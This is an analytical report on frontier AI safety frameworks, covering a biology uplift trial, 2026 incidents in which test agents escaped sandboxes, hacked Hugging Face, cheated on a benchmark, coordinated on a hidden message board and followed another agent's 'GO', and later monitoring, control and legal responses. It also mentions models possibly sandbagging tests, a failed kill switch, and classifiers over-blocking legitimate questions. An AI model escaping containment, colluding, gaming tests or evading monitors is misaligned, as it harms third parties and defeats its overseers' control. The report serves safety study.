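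Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Each worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. These included Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 from 7 August, two of the models that the companies had safeguarded as a precaution. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

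That measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

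Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and it is weaker evidence than the others because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment. But the AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five in a post-hoc statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead lower the chance by about a quarter. The model gave a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. Modest help is the most likely reading, although the main result alone would suggest none.

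### How much the trial settles

So few people in the internet group succeeded that the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

The lack of a significant main result should change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose a reader initially thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. The trial would fail to find a significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds and 95% of the time if it has no effect. After the result, the reader should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40% (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95)).

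The evidence on how often beginners succeed with AI is much better. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The group's success rate was also about half the 10% that Karnofsky gave as a possible trigger, and its tasks covered only part of the work he had in mind.

The comparison with the companies' thresholds is less reassuring. Anthropic's threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. The participants had about 156 hours, roughly a twelfth of a year's full-time work, and the rules forbade them to study between sessions or ask anyone for help. A real attacker might have more time and help, but would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory, put the stages together and release the weapon, none of which the trial covered. The trial could therefore understate or overstate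 what a real attacker could do, and nobody knows which.

The trial is most useful for showing the gap between a model's answers and what people achieve with them. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In one of the harder tasks, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

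Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. The two studies agree, but neither replicates the other, because RAND's used older models and assessed only written plans.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and the findings concern its members' safeguards. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, and registering the main measure in advance left little room to change it afterwards.

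### What the 2026 system cards report

Models have improved since the trial. In figures that Anterola and colleagues collected from system cards and outside tests, Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% on the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 about 41% and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, about 52%. Human experts scored about 22%. The trial is a reason not to treat these scores as predictions about beginners, since novices struggled even with Claude Opus 4, which already scored well above the experts. But beginners could gain more from models that make fewer mistakes, and people are becoming more practised at using AI. Laboratory automation may also take over some of the manual work that stopped the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

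Anthropic has tried to measure uplift more directly by scoring the protocols people produce with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold increase Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues point out that the groups were small and the figures had no margins of error, so the rise and the fall may not be real. A model that recognised the test could also have deliberately underperformed.

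In April 2026, Anthropic kept the lower threshold's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and judged that neither had crossed the upper one. Experts reviewed plans made with Mythos Preview and found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. On a biological design test, Mythos Preview outscored three-quarters of the human participants. Anthropic regards this result as an early sign of the more serious danger, but insufficient by itself. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5 as High and called its biological uplift "modest".

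In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes even the lower threshold. It added that the upper threshold, read literally, would apply to "many models already", because they give experts significant help. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and expected to revise the wording. A month later, version 3.3 of its policy changed the threshold for new kinds of weapon.

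A precaution that Anthropic said in May 2025 might be temporary has therefore lasted through several generations of models, although the company still can't say with confidence that any of them needed it. Its system cards now focus on ruling out the upper threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 likewise presents its biology tests as ruling out the Critical threshold.

### When everyone errs on the side of caution

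Critics of the common template mostly worry that companies will all overlook the same danger. In biology, companies could also make the opposite mistake and all overestimate the danger. If the tests overstate what a beginner can achieve, several companies may have added safeguards to models that did not need them, and their agreement would have made the mistake harder to see.

That mistake would cause real problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions and require extra computing power. It exempts approved organisations from some of the blocking, but they must first be vetted. Repeated false alarms could also make officials and the public less willing to believe a later warning.

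The precaution could still have been right, because leaving out necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and a successful attack would do $200 billion of damage, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe. The safeguards would be worth their cost if they reduced the chance of an attack by one in 2,000. The trial does not rule out a benefit of that size. Switching off an unnecessary classifier would also be much easier than reversing an epidemic, and Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before the trial had produced results.

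But the same arithmetic would justify precautions against almost any catastrophe, so a company cannot use it to decide which dangers deserve the most effort. Biology is the easiest area in which to take precautions because it has detailed tests, experienced advisers and a threshold that every member of the Forum accepts. Anthropic had strict safeguards for biology while it had no threshold for cyberattacks.

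The consensus may be too cautious about beginners and not cautious enough about people with some training. OpenAI's experts expected users with laboratory experience to gain the most, because those users could judge the agent's answers, but the trial excluded them. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to unskilled people. In OpenAI's framework, the High level covers helping novices make known weapons, and the part of the Critical level about helping people covers experts who develop new ones. A trained biologist who uses a model to make a known weapon faster fits neither description.

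In practice, the same classifiers block dangerous questions from novices and biologists alike. If a company lifted those safeguards because of evidence that novices gain little from its models, it would also remove the protection against trained people.

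## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the shared assumptions

The leading companies may have been more careful than necessary about biology, but the events of 2026 suggest that they were not careful enough about cyberattack. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents (models that act through software tools) had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Meta's case followed in August. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) referred to a string of cyber incidents at "every major AI lab". In September, Google confirmed a case from a test in May.

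When several companies have incidents within a few months, they may have relied on the same mistaken assumption. They may also have used the same supplier, trained their models in similar ways, or made ordinary mistakes at about the same time.

### The four cases

| Company | Date | Stage | What its framework required at that stage | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Internal test | Security controls for models rated High; safeguards throughout development only for models rated Critical | Network isolation, monitoring, and the response to earlier warnings |
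| Anthropic | Disclosed in July 2026 | Tests run with outside partners | No set safeguards, because the policy had no cyber threshold | Network isolation, which was misconfigured |
| Meta | August 2026 | Test | A risk rating that depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Possibly the contractor's set-up |
| Google | Test in May 2026, confirmed in September | Test | Safeguards against misuse only for external release; a judgement about loss of control before "high-risk" internal use | Possibly the set-up of the same contractor |

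OpenAI's case has the fullest public record. The company published a 37-page technical report, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It left its deployment safeguards off to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped their sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, reached the internet and searched for the answers. The search led them to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

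OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, two months earlier, when an agent in training left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work alone began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. The leaders handling the outage did not know what their colleagues had seen, so the security staff who rebuilt the service wiped the board without realising what it meant. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

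OpenAI had disclosed another case the day before it admitted its part in the attack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Neither case involved a publicly available version of a model.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of past cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. In one, a model uploaded malicious software to a public software library. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

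Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, another 141,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more incident (1 − e⁻³). Anthropic announced its findings after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows how a warning from one company can help the others, although this one came after the harm.

### Right about the danger, wrong about the stage

The assumption that danger lies in a few nameable domains held up fairly well, because the frameworks had identified the right kind of ability, cyberattack. OpenAI had listed it since 2023 and had treated its models as High in that category since February 2026. Anthropic had no threshold for it but had promised specialised tests, and its incidents happened during such tests. However, the agents also worked on their own for long periods and got round the controls on them. OpenAI had listed both abilities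 as Research Categories, which had no thresholds.

The incidents fit much less well with the assumption that danger arises mainly when a model is released or stolen. None of them involved a customer misusing a model or a thief stealing one. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September. Its May 2026 compliance document covered internal models "in some cases", where the risk was that a model might get round human oversight. Apollo Research and others had warned about internal use in 2025, when they had little evidence that companies were neglecting it.

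The July incident is weak evidence that OpenAI should have rated the model Critical. The model's agents found unknown flaws in software at both OpenAI and Hugging Face and used them without human guidance, which resembles part of the definition. But the definition requires a model to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the agents did it at only two companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported a simpler explanation for the incident from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the company had underestimated the model and was not monitoring it.

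That admission points to a gap in the if-then rule. A company applies stronger safeguards once tests suggest that a model is dangerous, so the rule does not require them during the first tests. For most dangers this is harmless, since a model cannot infect anyone by answering test questions about viruses, for example. But a hacking test can itself cause harm, because it gives a model that is able to hack the tools, the time and a reason to do so.

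Good testing practice widens this gap. The frameworks that METR compared include tests designed to draw out everything a model can do, and companies often remove the training or filters that make a model refuse. A more informative test may therefore also be more dangerous. The template called for these conditions without treating the test itself as a hazard, which is the strongest reason to think that the template contributed to the incidents.

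OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If so, the company had adequate safeguards but applied them at the wrong stage. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, already knowing what the agents had done.

A defender could correctly reply that the frameworks deal with severe harm and never promised to prevent every break-in. The July attack fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Hugging Face lost limited private data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the amount of damage depended largely on the goal they happened to be pursuing, which was to find answers to a test.

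### How much depended on the task

The agents' behaviour also depended on what OpenAI had asked them to do. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that reasoned the most tried the riskiest methods.

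Most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating. They continued attacking Hugging Face because they had inferred from reading about the benchmark online that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. A test that measured only hacking skill would not have shown how readily an agent takes orders from other agents.

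OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a part in the July attack, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards. Astra, a newer model that is much better at hacking, never tried. This suggests that a model's ability is not a good guide to how dangerous it is.

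The comparison weakens the assumption that danger comes from capabilities, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and had worked especially hard to train Astra to stay within its instructions. A model can also behave well in one setting and badly in another, or recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

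The companies had planned for misconduct by models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, quotes such plans from all three leading developers. Under Google DeepMind's, for instance, internal councils review the company's response when a model sets off an alert. But these plans mostly took effect only once a model had reached a certain level of capability, and the July agents caused trouble before OpenAI had recognised how capable they were.

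### Other explanations

Four companies had incidents within a few months. Independent errors rarely coincide, so the cluster is good evidence of some common cause, though it doesn't identify which. The incidents also seem closer together than they were, because companies searched their records after OpenAI's disclosure. Google's test, for example, had taken place two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

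Meta and Google used the same testing contractor. If one faulty set-up caused both incidents, they reflect a single mistake and reveal little about the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's attack needs a different explanation. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing contractor Irregular, as separate. Companies that rely on the same contractor will still tend to fail together, whatever their frameworks require.

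Configuration mistakes explain Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Such mistakes are not new, but they lead to more escapes when models look for a way out more often. Suppose a company sets up 5,000 tests and one in 1,000 has a gap in its isolation. If a model looks for a way out in 1% of tests, the company should expect 0.05 escapes. If it looks in half of them, the company should expect 2.5, which is 50 times as many, even though its engineers are no more careless than before.

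Similar training methods could account for that change. Developers widely use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that if the score doesn't capture what the researchers want, a model can score well without behaving as they intended. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Secret communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

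Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that account. The company traces the behaviour to training in May and June, but it asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

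The last explanation is poor management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on incident response. On this view, OpenAI could have prevented the attack without changing its framework if the team that saw the message board in May had been able to stop the training run. This explanation is persuasive and fits Carlucci and colleagues' finding that companies' public documents identified nobody responsible for pausing a model's use. It also counts against the assumption that the developer can judge the danger, because OpenAI had the evidence but did not put it together.

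These explanations are partly compatible. Training may have made the agents inclined to cheat, a gap or flaw let them out, and weak monitoring gave them time. The shared assumption helps explain why there was so little protection beyond the first barrier, because the companies had reserved their strongest safeguards for release. The case for this explanation is strong for OpenAI, which has extended its safeguards to the earlier stages. It is reasonable but less certain for Anthropic, and the Meta and Google incidents add little evidence.

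### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, but would now monitor all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

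In the new system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI allows 30 minutes to raise the alert and another 30 for staff to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

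In a second escape, on 20 September, an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reported. In July the agents had been active for 11 days after rebuilding their message board before they set off OpenAI's alarm. The September agent did much less and may have been easier to spot, but detection probably did improve. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed to stop the agent.

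OpenAI abandoned that training run and halted its most capable models again. This was one of several pauses in 2026.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The July attack and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning environments and non-essential training | Several weeks, around August | Its three incidents |
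| OpenAI | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days, to 1 October | The escape of 20 September |
| Anthropic | Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November | Stronger safeguards; Anthropic says no incident caused the delay |

Only the first of these pauses resulted largely from a capability threshold. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and its framework required safeguards during such a model's development. The September pause followed an agent's actions. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February but paused anyway, which gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act without a rigid promise. But a company that pauses by choice also decides for itself when to resume.

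In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job. It checks whether a job still has permission each time a model needs to produce output, and it blocks every request if Control Room itself fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene, whether by a person or a monitoring system. The stop mechanism is part of the software that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own.

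OpenAI described its wider safeguards on 18 November. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. It no longer gives frontier models live internet access in training, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that the model's own reliability matters more after the research stage, because employees can then give it access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code.

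OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The November post describes what the company does but does not replace the framework's thresholds, and it says the internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions. Outsiders therefore have a 2025 framework that OpenAI considers insufficient and a newer post that commits the company to less. OpenAI used the 2025 framework to clear Astra for release on 1 September, two weeks after saying it needed a broader approach.

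OpenAI has disbanded the team responsible for that framework. The Next Web reports that this happened in July and that OpenAI described it as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated OECD entry, adds that other groups took over the team's duties. Spreading this work might help if it brings safety staff closer to training, where the July problems started. But it also leaves fewer people whose main job is to warn the rest of the company when a model is too dangerous.

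### Safety cases for models in training

The main new element in OpenAI's approach is the safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and Google DeepMind already applied them to release and some internal use. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

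The idea of covering development as well as deployment predates the incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and counted training as part of development. This approach closes the gap in the if-then rule because developers must make their argument before the first test, not after its result.

Safety cases are difficult to write for training, however, because they normally describe a fixed system and a model in training keeps changing. OpenAI's agents became more inclined to probe their surroundings during a single run, so a case that was sound at the start could have been wrong by the end. There is also a risk that writing safety cases becomes routine. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and by November every agentic research job needed one. If staff write many of them from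 the same template, a mistake in the template will affect every job that relies on it.

### Are the remedies converging?

Anthropic at first distanced itself from OpenAI's response, telling Axios in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It nevertheless froze some of its training environments, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, and later suspended some tests that gave models internet access. By the end of November it was training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters and moving more than 100 further employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

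The two companies have arrived at much the same measures: stronger isolation, less internet access, more staff on safety, and delays to training. Both now accept that managing risk begins in training and continues through internal use. OpenAI said in September that it would work with other frontier developers on common standards. Axios found that all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it.

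Shared safety measures make sense when they are expensive, because a company that spends an extra 20% on monitoring loses ground to one that spends nothing. OpenAI complains that it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

Monitoring works best when a model reveals its intentions in its written reasoning, so companies that rely on it and train their models in similar ways could all start missing more bad actions at about the same time. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad actions when the model writes down what it plans to do and 30% when it does not. If the model writes down its plans 90% of the time, the monitor misses about 12% of bad actions. If further training reduces that 90% to 50%, the same monitor misses about 38%. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. It also used what it learned from the July attack to improve its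 monitors for reviewing past runs, so their success on that attack is weak evidence that they would catch something different.

OpenAI's latest proposal returns to the original template. On 30 November its leaders suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the requirements for the first limit would concern how well people can monitor a model. These requirements would address one of the faults the incidents exposed. The limits would still depend on capability, measured mainly by perplexity in combination with other tests.

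Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness matters a great deal here because the agents behind the July attack did the most reasoning. A model could have the same perplexity whether it reasoned for a minute or for days. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can check them.

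## What law has done to the template

OpenAI's proposed limits on superhuman AI would be another voluntary agreement, but frontier developers have also had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Lawmakers in both places started from practices that the companies already followed, so they may have written the companies' assumptions into law. The European rules also add dangers that the companies had left out.

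### Europe's four compulsory risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts spent nine months drafting its safety chapter, with comments from companies and civil society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

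The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance either, according to the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission lists six of the twelve companies in METR's comparison as signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A seventh, xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta, G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia are not on the list.

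The chapter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to look for risks in two ways. First, they list possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. The Code's examples include concentration of power, damage to democratic processes and harm to animals. Second, all signatories must assess four specified risks, whatever their own search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

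Measure 4.1 then requires the company to set measurable risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use different criteria, unless it is one of the four specified risks.

Measure 4.1 turns the assumption that danger comes from capabilities into a rule. In OpenAI's simulation after the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differed in how often they attacked the surrounding systems, and the more capable model never tried. A loss-of-control tier based only on that difference would not meet the measure, because the difference is in what the models tend to do. The company would have to tie the tier to a capability.

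The Code is broader than the companies' frameworks on several other points. It lists speed and irreversibility among six characteristics that may contribute to a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion requires a risk to have one or the other. Its list of dangerous propensities, written a year before OpenAI's agents set up their message board, includes "colluding" with other AI systems. Signatories must also assess risk throughout a model's life and proceed with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. But the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests are enough at earlier stages.

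The wide search could in principle catch slow harms, such as the benefits agency gradually losing its ability to work without AI. The Code treats the number of people and businesses using a model as a possible source of risk, and no test of the model would measure that number. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could put dependence on its list, then remove it on the grounds that an older model could assess benefit claims just as well.

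Signatories must also do some of the things that SaferAI found missing from the frameworks. They must include open-ended testing, add a safety margin, and estimate the probability and severity of each risk. But the open-ended testing explores risks the company has already identified, and the company can give its estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. The Code doesn't require the numerical risk tolerance that SaferAI wanted.

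The rules on outside testers are firmer. A signatory must have independent evaluators test each systemic risk before release, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The signatory chooses the evaluators, but it cannot normally delay publication of the post-release findings by more than 30 business days.

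One clause resembles the exceptions companies allow themselves when rivals are careless. It exempts a model from the security requirements if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for a single model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But a developer who releases the weights of a powerful model also lowers the legal standard for everyone with a weaker one.

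### California holds companies to their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework, review it every year, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

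The framework has to explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. METR quotes this clause beside Measure 4.1. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, though they have to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

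The law's force comes from requiring the company to comply with whatever it has published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue limit and less for larger ones. If a company could save $20 million by skipping a promised test that would delay a launch, and had a 10% chance of being found out, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000. Bad publicity and the loss of customers' trust would probably deter the company more than the fine.

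SB 53 does not provide for regular checks, so it is uncertain whether violations will be discovered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning for a stricter federal law, but it describes the gap accurately, and SB 53's whistleblower protections only partly fill it.

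Penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less, such as by writing that they "may consider" a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. These gaps are consistent with cautious drafting, but they are not strong evidence that the law caused it, since SaferAI had found the same weaknesses in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

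Earlier proposals would have given outsiders more say. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader predecessor to SB 53 that included third-party audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final text only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), the senator behind both bills predicted that audits might return under the next governor.

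In September 2026 California created a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. It also created a register of auditors and set standards for their independence. One of the legislators responsible said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the law's annual independent audits the first such requirement for large frontier developers. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* says the audits begin in 2028 and concern compliance. An auditor might therefore confirm that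 a company has followed its framework without asking whether the framework covers the right dangers.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, and warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

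| Risk in the legal document | Place in the Preparedness Framework | What the legal tiers describe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked Category | Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical | In use |
| CBRN weapons | Biology and chemistry tracked; nuclear and radiological weapons only studied | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical almost word for word, for biology and chemistry | In use |
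| Harmful manipulation | Absent | No tiers | Exploratory |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; undermining safeguards only studied | Autonomy, deception and the ability to evade monitoring | Exploratory, except for self-improvement |

The legal document adds little on cyberattack and biology beyond a lower first tier. It also adds nuclear and radiological weapons, but mostly in name, because OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

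Loss of control is the largest addition. A model reaches Tier 2 if it performs like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when OpenAI monitors its written reasoning. It reaches Tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

These tiers were already public in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack would not clearly have met them. The agents went unnoticed partly because OpenAI was not watching closely, so the attack is little evidence of whether they could have evaded good monitoring. The document also doesn't tie any tier to particular safeguards. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the remaining risk is too high, but the document doesn't specify how much risk is too high.

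The Preparedness Framework is more definite, especially in requiring safeguards during a Critical model's development, but OpenAI has named the other document as its framework under California law. OpenAI's firmest promise may therefore be harder to enforce than its vaguer ones. The attorney general could argue that the two documents belong together, because the legal one says they jointly describe OpenAI's practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. No court has ruled on that argument.

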